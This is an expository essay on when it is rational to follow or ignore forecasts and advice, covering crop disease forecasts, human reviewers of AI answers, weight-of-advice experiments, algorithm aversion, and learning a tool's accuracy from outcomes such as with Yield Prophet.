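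In *Deriving Decision Rules*, Yuen (2006) expects growers to accept forecasts more widely for pests that occur about half the time, because past experience is then a poor guide to what will happen. That is a reasonable rule when nobody knows the growers' costs. But for the grower in the example, the forecast stops being useful at a prior of exactly 0.5. A forecast can help her most when her prior is near her own threshold, which may be well below 0.5 if the spray is cheap and the crop is valuable.

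In *The Value of Plant Disease Early-Warning Systems*, a study for the US Department of Agriculture, Roberts, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2006) modelled the value of warnings about soybean rust, a fungal disease. They calculated that a typical Corn Belt farm should do nothing if the probability of rust was below 19%, spray in advance if it was above 63%, and otherwise monitor its fields and treat any infection. The warnings were worth most to farmers whose own estimate of that probability, before any warning, was 19% or 63%, because the best action changes at those points. In four other regions, a forecast that resolved only a fifth of the uncertainty was worth nothing to the typical farm. The study modelled what farmers should do, so it doesn't show how many ignored the warnings because the warnings were worth nothing to them.

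### Two forecasts for wheat

Forecasts vary widely in how much they can change a grower's decision. Hughes, McRoberts and Burnett (2015), in *Information Graphs for Binary Predictors*, use figures for a forecast of Fusarium head blight, a fungal disease of wheat, based on 50 observations in North America, each covering one place in one year. The forecast had a sensitivity of 0.833 and a specificity of 0.844. Epidemics occurred in 36% of the observations. The probability of an epidemic rose to 75% after a warning and fell to 10% after an all-clear, so the forecast could guide any grower whose threshold for acting lay between those two figures.

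The same forecast would be less useful in other places. *Information Graphs Incorporating Predictive Values of Disease Forecasts* (Hughes, Reed and McRoberts, 2020) considers it with priors of 5% and 85%. Its likelihood ratios are 5.33 for a warning and 0.198 for an all-clear, so a warning would raise the 5% to 22%, and an all-clear would lower the 85% to 53%. A grower with a threshold of 20% would narrowly decide to spray after a warning where the prior is 5%, and would spray whatever the forecast where it is 85%. The sensitivity figure comes from only 18 epidemics, so the two-point margin between 22% and the threshold isn't much to rely on.

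Yuen and Mila give figures for a much weaker predictor. It recommends whether to treat wheat for eyespot, a disease that attacks the base of the stem. Treatment was justified in 41 of 58 fields, or 71%. The predictor recommended it for 28 of those 41, but also for 10 of the other 17. The chance that a field needed treatment was therefore 74% when the predictor recommended it and 65% when it didn't. A grower could ignore the predictor unless her threshold for treating fell between 65% and 74%.

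Swedish farmers had less freedom to ignore another eyespot scheme, which awarded points for risk factors such as the weather and the previous crop. Its author wrote that it was of limited use for predicting when to use fungicide. Yuen recounts in *Disease management decisions* (2002) that Sweden's agriculture ministry still required it of farmers who applied for certain environmental subsidies. He compared the points with infection in Swedish wheat fields in the spring of 1987 and 1988 and found them of little use, although he didn't have enough data from later in the season to test them against the final damage. A farmer who added up the points to get the subsidy may therefore have been right to ignore the total.

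### Unequal losses and risk aversion

The threshold reflects the fact that the grower's two possible mistakes have different costs. A needless spray wastes 40. A missed spray costs her 160 more than spraying would have, because she loses 200 but saves the 40. In general,

action threshold = cost of needless action ÷ (cost of needless action + cost of missed action).

For the grower this is 40/(40 + 160) = 0.2. *Perceptions of Disease Risk*, by McRoberts, Hall and colleagues (2011), explains growers' decisions mainly by the cost of such errors and the grower's own estimate of the probability of disease. One of its measures is expected regret, the average extra cost of a choice compared with the best choice in hindsight. At a probability of 0.2, spraying and not spraying both have an expected regret of 32.

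A forecast can become useless when the crop becomes more valuable, even if the forecast and the disease stay the same. If the possible loss is 800 instead of 200, the threshold for spraying falls to 0.05. A grower with a prior of 0.2, who gained most from the forecast in the table, should now spray even after an all-clear, because the all-clear lowers the risk only to 0.06. Someone who saw her ignore the forecast might think she was stubborn or timid.

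Researchers must choose a threshold to estimate how much spraying a forecast could save. *Forecasting severe grape downy mildew attacks using machine learning* found that growers in Bordeaux could cut their treatments by 53% compared with average practice in 2010, and 63% compared with 2013, by waiting to start until the predicted probability of a severe attack passed 0.5. But that threshold is best only if a needless treatment and a missed one cost the same. A grower who stands to lose much more from mildew than from spraying should start spraying at a lower probability, and would save fewer treatments.

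Researchers often attribute such caution to risk aversion, a willingness to accept a lower average return in exchange for less variation. Gent, De Wolf and Pethybridge (2011), in *Perceptions of Risk, Risk Aversion, and Barriers to Adoption of Decision Support Systems*, say that growers' perceptions of risk and their aversion to it can slow the adoption of decision tools. Perceiving a high risk is different from being averse to risk. A grower who thinks disease is likely has a high prior, while a risk-averse grower may have the same prior as her neighbour but mind a bad year more.

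Risk aversion can lead a grower either to ignore a forecast or to use it, depending on her prior. Suppose a grower minds a loss of 200 as much as her neighbour would mind 400, perhaps because it could cost her the farm. Her threshold is then 0.1, and the forecast from the first example can change her decision for priors between about 0.03 and 0.31. With a prior of 0.4, she should spray whatever the forecast, though it could still change her neighbour's decision. With a prior of 0.05, she should spray after a warning and her neighbour should ignore it.

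In the soybean study, risk aversion affected the value of a forecast less than farmers' prior beliefs or the forecast's accuracy did. Roberts and colleagues calculated that a strongly risk-averse farmer in the Corn Belt would value the best forecast they considered at $4.89 an acre, compared with $6.01 for a farmer who cared only about average profit. The worst forecast was worth $0.37 an acre to the risk-averse farmer and $0.22 to the other. Risk-averse farmers value a good forecast less because acting on it can make profits more variable, as farmers skip protection more often.

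If the only evidence that a grower is risk-averse is that she sprayed after an all-clear, calling her risk-averse doesn't explain why she sprayed. She may have thought disease was more likely beforehand than the researcher assumed, doubted the forecast, or had more to lose. She may also have wanted the spray for another reason. Roberts and colleagues note that in the 2005 harvest, sprayed American soybean fields had higher yields than unsprayed ones even where there was no rust, which suggests that the fungicide had controlled other pests.

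Researchers who want to explain tool use by risk aversion have to measure risk aversion separately, for example by asking growers to choose between gambles, and then test whether it predicts who uses the tool. Barham, Chavas and colleagues did this for genetically modified seed among grain farmers in the American Midwest, in *The Roles of Risk and Ambiguity in Technology Adoption*. Risk aversion had only a small effect on when farmers adopted modified soybeans. Aversion to ambiguity, a dislike of not knowing the probabilities, made them adopt modified maize sooner. The researchers suggest that this was because the maize often resists insects, which makes pest damage less uncertain. The study is about seed rather than forecasts, but it gives a reason not to assume that cautious farmers are slow to adopt new things.

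A choice can also be right for the grower but harm others. Repeated spraying encourages fungi that resist the fungicide, and most of the harm is spread across the whole region. Hughes and Burnett (2015) point out in *Integrating experience, evidence and expertise in the crop protection decision process* that the effect of one farmer's decision may seem negligible compared with everyone else's. If growers had to pay for the resistance they caused, their thresholds for spraying would be higher and they would have more reason to follow advice not to spray.

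### Doubting an answer from an AI system

A reviewer of AI advice faces a similar choice, but considers the probability that the answer is wrong instead of the probability of disease. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no answers and is right 95% of the time. The reviewer has some skill, and doubts 60% of the wrong answers but only 10% of the right ones.

Of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong. The reviewer doubts 30 of the wrong answers and 95 of the 950 right ones, so only 24% of the 125 doubted answers are wrong. Overriding all 125 would correct 30 errors but introduce 95, lowering accuracy from 95% to 88.5%. If the reviewer instead checked each doubted answer conclusively, that would correct the 30 errors without introducing any, raising accuracy to 98%.

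The reviewer's doubts do carry information. Their likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so a doubt is six times as probable when the answer is wrong as when it is right. But the odds that an answer is wrong start at 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, and a doubt raises them only to 6 to 19. If both kinds of error cost the same, overriding pays only when the answer is more likely to be wrong than right, which means odds above 1. Starting from 1 to 19, this requires a likelihood ratio above 19. For a system that is right with probability *a*, the rule is

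override only if the likelihood ratio of the doubt is greater than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

A ratio of 19 is hard to reach. A reviewer who doubts 60% of wrong answers would have to doubt fewer than 3.2% of right ones. A reviewer who doubted every wrong answer and 10% of right ones would have a ratio of only 10, so overriding would still do harm.

The same reviewer could safely override a less accurate system. The table shows how many decisions in 1,000 would be correct with the original system and with one that is right 80% of the time, assuming the reviewer spots errors equally well in both.

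| What the reviewer does | System right 95% of the time | System right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 950 | 800 |
| Overrides every doubted answer | 885 | 840 |
| Checks every doubted answer | 980 | 920 |

For this reviewer, overriding stops being worthwhile once the system is right more than six times in seven, or about 86% of the time. If an organisation upgrades its software but keeps the same reviewers, with the same skill and instructions, their review could therefore go from helpful to harmful.

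The rule also changes when one kind of mistake is more harmful than the other. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, and the reviewer should override the system whenever they doubt it. Accuracy would still fall to 88.5%, but the 30 errors avoided would have done more harm than the 95 introduced. A hospital might accept this trade-off when the system has cleared a scan and overriding it means a second test.

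### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, so it isn't always better than accepting. Let *q* be the probability that a doubted answer is wrong, *W* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *R* the cost of rejecting a right one. Without a check, the reviewer expects to lose *qW* by accepting and (1 − *q*)*R* by overriding, and should choose whichever is smaller. A conclusive check removes that loss. So

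a check is worth making if it costs less than the smaller of *qW* and (1 − *q*)*R*.

If accepting a wrong answer and overriding a right one each cost 100, the reviewer of the 95% system expects to lose 24 by accepting a doubted answer and 76 by overriding it. Checking a doubted answer is therefore worth up to 24. Of the 875 answers that the reviewer doesn't doubt, 20 are wrong, so checking one of those is worth only about 2.3. If a check costs 10, the reviewer should check the doubted answers rather than override them, and accept the rest without checking.

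The option of monitoring made a similar difference to the soybean farmers. Spraying in advance cost $25.63 an acre. Monitoring cost $6.71, and a farmer who found rust could then treat it for another $13.81, though with a larger loss of yield. Based on the study's profit figures, a farmer who could only spray in advance or do nothing should spray once the probability of rust reached about 39%. When monitoring was also an option, it was the best choice at probabilities from 19% to 63%.

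A check can help without being conclusive. Suppose the reviewer's check gives the right result 90% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong, and the reviewer overrides only when the check also indicates that the answer is wrong. That result has a likelihood ratio of 9, so it raises the odds of error from 6:19 to 54:19. On average, the reviewer would correct 27 errors and introduce 9.5, and accuracy would be 96.75%.

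### What the calculations assume

All these results depend on knowing how accurate the source is, which people learn imperfectly from experience. Althuizen, Reichel and Wierenga (2013), in *The harmful neglect of decision support systems*, found that users' views of business software could differ so much from its performance that they might neglect effective systems or adopt ineffective ones. Average accuracy can also mislead reviewers. If the 95% system is right only 80% of the time on unusual cases, a reviewer who recognises such a case should after all override an answer they doubt.

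People also tend to revise their beliefs too little when they see new evidence. Hughes and Burnett describe a classic puzzle with two urns, one holding 70% red balls and 30% blue, the other the reverse. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin and draws 12 balls, putting each one back, and 8 are red. Most people put the chance that it is the mainly red urn at about 75%, but Bayes's theorem gives 97%. So although ignoring a forecast is sometimes rational, a grower who underrates evidence in this way could ignore one that should have changed her decision.

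Multiplying by a likelihood ratio is valid only if the new evidence isn't already part of the prior. A grower might raise her estimate because June was wet, then receive a warning from the program based on the same rain. If she multiplies her raised odds by the warning's likelihood ratio of four, she counts the rain twice. Hughes and Burnett warn that this problem grows with the number of risk factors in a forecast. Likewise, a reviewer who checks an answer by asking the same system again may get the same mistake.

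The reviewer's 60% also depends on nobody trying to get errors past the review. A fraudster who learns what makes the reviewer suspicious can avoid it. If the reviewer doubts only 10% of the fraudulent applications that the system has wrongly approved, the same share as for honest ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a doubt is not evidence for or against fraud.

Rare disasters are even harder to allow for. Suppose that one of the 50 wrong answers would do 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary error, and that the reviewer is as likely to doubt it as any other wrong answer. Accepting a wrong answer would then do about 21 times as much harm, on average, as rejecting a right one. Overriding every answer the reviewer doubts becomes the better policy, even though it still lowers accuracy to 88.5%. But that conclusion depends on an error that occurs once in 1,000 answers, and a reviewer could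 work for months without seeing one.

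## How much weight people give to advice from people and machines

People also revise their views too little when the new evidence is someone else's opinion. Most research on this uses the judge-adviser experiment, which measures how much a piece of advice changes a person's judgment.

### The judge-adviser experiment

The participant, known as the judge, first estimates a number, such as the distance between two cities, without advice. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's estimate of the same number. The adviser may be another participant, an expert or an algorithm, and doesn't have to argue for the estimate. The judge then makes a final estimate, sometimes with a reward for accuracy.

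The weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a grower expects a yield of 3.0 tonnes a hectare, an agronomist tells her 4.0, and she settles on 3.3. She has moved 0.3 of the 1.0 tonne between her estimate and the agronomist's, so the weight she gave the advice is 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it fully.

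The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. When the two are close, a trivial change can look like complete reliance. For example, a grower who moves from 3.0 to 3.1 on advice of 3.1 scores 1. Researchers usually score a person who moves away from the advice as 0, which raises the average slightly.

People usually give their own opinion more weight than an adviser's, which Yaniv and Kleinberger named egocentric discounting. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that advice received an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, because studies that found small weights seem to be missing from the published record. The age, sex and national culture of the person receiving the advice made no detectable difference, though very few participants were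 children or over 65.

### How far people should move

The best weight depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. Suppose neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. Let *s* be the size of the judge's typical error and *t* the adviser's (strictly, the standard deviations). If the judge moves a share *w* of the way to the advice, the average squared error of the final estimate is

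(1 − *w*)²*s*² + *w*²*t*².

This is smallest where its slope is zero, that is, where (1 − *w*)*s*² = *wt*². Solving for *w* gives

best weight = *s*² ÷ (*s*² + *t*²).

When the judge's estimate and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight to give the advice is 0.5, a plain average. The table compares the best weight with the average weight people give, 0.39, on a scale where the squared error of the judge's unaided estimate is 100.

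| Adviser's typical error | Best weight | Squared error at best weight | Squared error at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the judge's | 0.80 | 20 | 41 |
| Same as the judge's | 0.50 | 50 | 52 |
| One and a half times the judge's | 0.31 | 69 | 71 |
| Twice the judge's | 0.20 | 80 | 98 |

Discounting an equally good adviser adds almost no error, but discounting a much better one doubles the remaining squared error. The usual benchmark weight of 0.5 is therefore too low for experiments with expert advisers, as the thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out. It adds that people gave advice less than the best weight in studies where researchers can work that weight out, including those in Yaniv and Kleinberger's (2000) *Advice Taking in Decision Making*.

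People give more weight to advice when the adviser's description suggests higher quality. Bailey and colleagues found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers described as low, neutral and high in quality. But a description can be wrong, and the researchers could determine the advice's actual accuracy for only 35% of their results.

The table also overstates how much people gain from advice, because it assumes that they move 39% of the way towards it every time. Himmelstein (2022) reanalysed several advice experiments and found that the weights clustered at three points, with judges either ignoring the advice, compromising or adopting it fully. A judge who ignores an equally good adviser 61% of the time and copies the adviser the other 39% also has an average weight of 0.39, but gains nothing, because each final estimate is still one person's guess.

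A larger group of advisers should have more influence. If the judge and two advisers are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, the advisers' average should get a weight of two-thirds. With eight advisers, it should get eight-ninths. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) report that people instead give advice about the same total weight whether it comes from two, four or eight people.

Advice is less useful when the adviser's errors resemble the judge's own, as they may if both rely on the same evidence. If their estimates are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is still 0.5. But if each estimate alone has an expected squared error of 100, averaging them reduces it to only 80 when their errors have a correlation of 0.6, compared with 50 when the errors are uncorrelated. If the adviser's typical error is twice the judge's and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight on the advice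 is zero.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of what they already knew. On average, seeing the predictions did not improve their performance. Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would address only the underweighting, and they would still double-count the evidence they shared with the AI.

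### Why people hold back

One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. The grower remembers how thin the crop was at the bottom of the slope, but the agronomist gave her only a number, 4.0. *Seeking advice* calls this the informational asymmetry account. Bailey and colleagues cite some support for it, since people take more advice when they say they know little or when the task is hard.

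*Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes discounting to confidence in one's first answer combined with little trust in the advice. These two attitudes help predict how far someone will move toward the advice, but they don't explain why people are so confident. People may be confident because they know their own reasons, in which case the explanation based on confidence and the one based on knowing one's reasons describe the same process.

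Another possibility is that people fear bad advice more than they value good advice, so they treat an adviser with no reputation much like a poor one. The small gap between the weight given to poor advisers (0.32) and neutral ones (0.37) fits this. Bailey and colleagues interpret the two weights as no different, although one of their models found a statistically significant gap.

People may also discount advice out of a habit that works well elsewhere. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, from the same thesis, accepts that participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but argues that trusting too easily can do them serious harm in the rest of their lives. A stranger in a laboratory has no reason to mislead anyone about the distance between two cities, but someone selling fungicide might have a reason to mislead a farmer. If this is right, farmers who discount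 advice are not necessarily making the mistake that participants make in the experiments.

The existing results don't settle which explanation is right. Paying people for accuracy made no clear difference once Bailey and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies, so laziness is probably not the main cause. The habit account predicts that people will discount advice less when they are sure the source has nothing to gain from misleading them, and researchers could test this.

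### When people prefer the machine's advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to prefer human advice to a machine's even when the machine's is at least as good. The idea became popular after a 2015 paper found that people lose trust in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing either make a mistake. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore published evidence of the opposite preference, which they called algorithm appreciation.

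*Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises eight experiments. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. This held when 202 participants made a visual estimate and when 286 predicted romantic attraction, a task where other researchers had expected people to be averse to algorithms. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. It also didn't extend to 70 national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. They relied on the algorithm less than 301 laypeople did, and heavily discounted advice from any source.

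People can show algorithm appreciation, giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than from a person, and still discount both. For example, a judge who gives a weight of 0.35 to a person's advice and 0.45 to advice from an equally accurate algorithm prefers the algorithm, but gives both less weight than their accuracy warrants. The same judge would greatly underuse a much better algorithm and still be counted in the results as showing algorithm appreciation.

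More recent judge-adviser experiments have also found algorithm appreciation. In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues tested whether mixing human and algorithmic advice would reduce aversion to algorithms. They gave everyone identical advice under different labels and showed participants that the algorithm was good but not perfect, which should have produced aversion. Neither study found any, and people discounted the advice less when they thought an algorithm had at least partly generated it.

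Lu, a management researcher at MIT, and seven co-authors looked for a pattern in 163 earlier studies, as described in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. According to MIT Sloan, they found that people prefer AI for a task when they both think it is more capable than a human and don't think the task calls for personal treatment. Forecasting sales is one such task. Otherwise people tend to prefer a human.

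This could explain why developers and farmers see the same tool differently. A developer may think predicting wheat disease is much like predicting sales, while the Norfolk farmer whose three farms had different rainfall may think it is more like a diagnosis that depends on knowing the patient.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found that responses to AI also varied with the name a study gave the system and the field the system worked in. On average, people were slightly averse to AI, responding 0.21 standard deviations less favourably to it than to humans. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person dealing with a human would respond more favourably than one dealing with AI about 56% of the time. The researchers argue that consumer resistance to AI is changing quickly and is often an artefact of how it is studied.

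The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated it. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Judge-adviser experiments may so often find algorithm appreciation because participants, although they act on the advice, are answering questions with little personal relevance, such as the distance between two cities.

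Results can depend on the measure used, even within one experiment. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept algorithmic advice than human advice but agreed with it just as often. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviews economic experiments published since 2020 and concludes that neither aversion nor appreciation is an adequate summary, since people may underuse good systems and rely too much on poor ones.

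### What wheat farmers said they would pay

Research on consumers suggests that farmers choosing a fungicide would prefer advice from a person, because they have a lot at stake and often know a human adviser well. *Algorithm Aversion in Farmers' Intention to Use Decision Support Tools* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) tested this in an online survey of 250 German arable farmers in autumn 2024. The paper describes the sample as representative and the results as preliminary.

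The survey had two parts, presented in random order. In one, farmers used a seven-point scale to rate statements about how well they expected an AI tool to perform, whether they intended to use one, and how anxious they felt about AI (16 of the statements). In the other, they stated how much they would pay for fungicide advice for their wheat from a human adviser and from an AI tool.

Each farmer made the payment choice three times. Each time, the adviser and the tool each had a past success rate of 85%, 90% or 95%. The adviser's rate was different each time, while the tool's was drawn at random and could repeat. A rate of 90% meant that in nine cases out of ten, following the advice had led to a better economic result than the farmer's previous management. The researchers told farmers that everything else was the same, including the data needed and the time taken.

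The results include two main coefficients, each with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the model is right:

- For the intention to use an AI tool, the effect of AI anxiety was −0.56, with an interval from −1.03 to 0.00. Among farmers who expected the same performance from the tool, the more anxious ones were less inclined to use it.
- For payment, the effect was −0.35, with an interval from −0.40 to −0.31. At the same difference in success rates, more anxious farmers offered less for the tool relative to the human adviser.

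These coefficients describe how answers change with anxiety. They don't mean that farmers would pay 35% less for AI advice, or that 56% of farmers are averse to it. The interval for intention reaches zero, so the evidence for a link with anxiety is much weaker for intention than for payment.

The coefficients don't show that anxiety causes the reluctance, either. The researchers randomised the success rates but couldn't randomise the farmers' anxiety. Most of the farmers reported rather bad experiences with earlier decision tools and good or excellent ones with their human adviser, and those experiences could have made them both anxious and unwilling to pay. The model also estimated anxiety from both parts of the survey together, so the payments affected the anxiety scores used to explain them.

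A later version of the paper, *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?* (Massfeller, Hermann and colleagues, 2025), reports that most farmers would value an AI tool as much as a human adviser only if it performed 11–30% better or, with equal performance, cost 21–56% less. If the adviser charged €100, these farmers would switch to an equally good tool only if its price fell to between €44 and €79, depending on the farmer.

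The largest advantage any farmer saw for the tool was a 95% success rate against 85%, which is 10 percentage points, or 12% in relative terms. Almost all of the performance range from 11% to 30% must therefore come from extending the model beyond the choices farmers actually made. Taken literally, a farmer who required a 30% advantage over an adviser with an 85% success rate would want a tool that succeeded more than 100% of the time. It is safer to conclude that, for some farmers, no achievable accuracy would make up for the absence of a person.

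Some of that preference may be reasonable. A success rate measures how often advice helped, not how much, and farmers may expect larger gains from someone who knows their farm. They may also doubt that a 95% rate from other people's fields applies to their own. The survey asked farmers to assume that the two sources were otherwise the same, but they may not have managed to.

The study involved no real purchases or spraying, so it doesn't show whether these farmers would refuse a real tool at a real price, or ignore its advice once they had it. It also couldn't measure the weight of advice, because farmers made no fungicide decision before or after seeing a recommendation. The doctoral dissertation *Farmers' Behavior and Policy Design in the Era of Smart Farming Technology* (Maßfeller, 2026) includes the study and suggests that farmers might overcome their aversion by learning from one another.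 A field trial could test both the aversion and this remedy by selling the same recommendations under different labels and recording what farmers sprayed.

### Teachers correcting a wrong mark

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review an invented pupil's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. The researchers randomly varied whether it was too harsh or too lenient, and whether they attributed it to a colleague or to an AI grading system.

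The researchers changed the direction of the error by changing the pupil's work. Each exercise had five answers and a list of which were correct. In the harsh version four were correct, so the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version one was correct, so the fair mark was 2. Teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be three points out in either version.

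| Error in the mark | Average gap, human label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 | +0.300 (0.104 to 0.496) |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 | −0.108 (−0.627 to 0.412) |

The adjusted differences account for characteristics such as teachers' experience, subject and county. Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from AI, leaving a gap about 22% larger than when the mark was labelled as human. For lenient marks, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A separate test, however, found that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient.

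The label accounts for only a small part of the teachers' error. When a harsh mark was labelled as a colleague's, teachers still ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average, although they had a list of the correct answers in front of them. They did worse on lenient marks under both labels. Some were probably influenced by seeing the 5 first, and some may have disagreed that a pupil with one correct answer deserved only 2. The experiment can't separate these causes because it didn't collect a mark from each teacher before showing the suggested one.

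Goulas and colleagues think teachers deferred to the harsh AI because harshness made it seem competent. Their analysis attributes 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility; these shares overlap, so they total more than 100%. They asked teachers about these perceptions only after the teachers had given their marks, and they call the evidence suggestive. Their explanation also conflicts with another of their results, that teachers rated the AI as less able than the human grader in both versions, although harshness narrowed the gap.

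On a scale from −5 to +5, these teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and their average rating of how ethical it would be was −1.33. Yet they let the AI's harsh marks stand more than a colleague's. Anyone relying on an attitude survey like the one the German farmers answered would have predicted the opposite.

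## How experience builds or destroys trust

People who use a tool repeatedly can judge it by its results. They get a recommendation, decide what to do, see the outcome, and revise their trust before the next recommendation. If this loop works, a grower who starts with a poor idea of how accurate a forecast is ends up with a good one. But the outcome may come late, depend mostly on luck, or go unnoticed.

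### Where the loop breaks

Outcomes usually come late in farming. Hunt, van Rees and colleagues report in *Yield Prophet* that demand for the Australian yield-forecasting service of the same name peaked in August and September 2005, when most subscribers were deciding whether to give their crops more nitrogen. Growers harvest months later, when they may have forgotten how confident the forecast was, and frost or disease may also have affected the yield.

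Luck can also make good advice look bad. Suppose a forecast gives a 70% chance of a good season, so a grower buys extra fertiliser, and the season turns out poor. If the program's probabilities are accurate, a poor season will follow such a forecast three times in ten. If the program is worthless, and good and poor seasons are equally common, it will happen five times in ten. The poor season should therefore multiply her odds that the program is accurate rather than worthless by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. She should trust it somewhat less, but one poor season is a weak reason to stop using it.

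A person's decision can prevent them from learning whether a machine's advice was right. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan model this mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*. In their main example, a doctor supervises a machine that recommends whether to take a biopsy, and finds out whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. They call this verification bias. Under some conditions, the doctor never determines whether the machine is better and keeps regularly overruling it without ever fully ignoring it. The doctor can also end up wrongly believing that the machine is better. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from the researchers' business school, points out that people may therefore keep overriding a machine without inherently mistrusting it.

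When a farmer sprays after a warning, the spray can prevent the disease that would have shown the warning was right. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8, and the disease is present in 20 of 100 cases.

| Message | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| All-clear | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Both | 80 | 20 | 80% |

The tool is right 80% of the time overall, but people who always follow it see only some of the results. A doctor sees results only after warnings, half of which are right, while a grower sees them only after all-clears, 94% of which are right. The grower could check the warnings by leaving a strip of the field unsprayed after each one, at the risk of losing the crop on that strip.

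### Yield Prophet

Yield Prophet came from work by CSIRO and the Birchip Cropping Group, a farmer-run organisation with 450 member farms in north-west Victoria. In 2001 they began testing APSIM, the crop simulator from the FARMSCAPE project, on local fields. In 2002 they faxed yield forecasts for five typical fields to every member each month. Hochman and Lilley write that the first fax, on 15 May, already indicated a very poor season, and that later ones were increasingly definite. The season turned out to be the worst that the group's farmers could remember. Few of them had trusted the simulator enough to change what they did, but its correct forecasts gave it what Hochman and Lilley call "qualified credibility".

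That seems about the right response. Suppose a farmer thought there was a 20% chance that the simulator could predict a disastrous season. If it could, it might warn of four disasters in five, and if it couldn't, it might still warn of one in ten by chance. The warning in 2002 then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8, which raises the farmer's odds that the simulator can predict disasters from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. An extreme forecast that comes true is much stronger evidence than a correct forecast of an average year, because a useless program would seldom predict an extreme year correctly by chance.

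The service went online in 2004 with 47 growers and had 236 a year later. By 2018, according to Hochman and Lilley, 1,686 growers and 377 advisers had used it on 4,949 fields. Most growers stayed for only a year or two, but some may have left because they had learned what they needed, not because they had lost trust.

New subscribers could have formed opposite opinions of the program depending partly on whether they joined in 2006 or 2007. The online version simulates the crop up to the present using the season's actual weather, then simulates the rest of the season 100 times, once with the weather from each of the past 100 years. This gives the probabilities of a range of possible yields, and the range narrows as harvest approaches. In the drought of 2006, the program indicated early on that profitable yields were unlikely in the Birchip region. *Yield Prophet® 2006* (Hochman, Hunt and colleagues,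 2006) reported that this had saved many subscribers from spending too much on their crops. *Yield Prophet 2007* (Hochman, Hunt and Long, 2007) reported that acting on the probabilities given early and halfway through that season had not worked out.

Farmers can check simulations against their own past seasons instead of waiting for new outcomes. A farmer with 15 years of yield records can make 15 comparisons in an afternoon. The third paper in the series *Re-inventing model-based decision support with Australian dryland farmers* presents five cases in which the simulator gained credibility with farmers. It proposes that scientists start from the farmers' immediate questions, fit the simulation to their situation, and later review the season's results with them.

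A good match with past yields is limited evidence, though. A simulation of a past season can use recorded rainfall, so it tests how well the program models crops but not whether it can forecast a season that has barely begun. A scientist who knows the past yields can also adjust the settings until the program reproduces them. Holding back data from a few seasons until the settings are final would make the test fairer.

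Yield Prophet also compared simulated yields with actual ones after each harvest and sent users the results. Hunt and colleagues report that in 2005, 49% of the simulations were within half a tonne per hectare of the actual yield. In fields with properly measured soil, the figure was 68%. A grower who had picked a roughly similar soil from the program's library might therefore blame the simulator for a bad result caused by the soil data she had given it. Both figures include only fields for which someone sent in the yield.

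In the fourth paper in the series, Hochman, van Rees and colleagues (2009) add that growers could use the program to follow a crop during the season and review the likely consequences of earlier decisions. Growers get feedback sooner this way, but it comes from the simulator, so they can't use it to check whether the simulator is right.

### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose a grower wants to know whether a tool is right 90% of the time or only 80%. She counts its right recommendations and concludes that it is better than 80% if the count is high enough. She accepts a 5% risk that an 80% tool will fool her, and wants an 80% chance of recognising a 90% tool. The number of outcomes she needs is roughly

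[(1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.9 × 0.1)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 83.

The square roots are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong result at each accuracy. The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal-curve values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. A grower who makes one sowing decision a year from age 20 to 70 sees only about 50 outcomes.

The number depends heavily on which accuracies she wants to tell apart.

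| Accuracy of the tool | Accuracy to rule out | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 83 |
| 95% | 90% | 184 |

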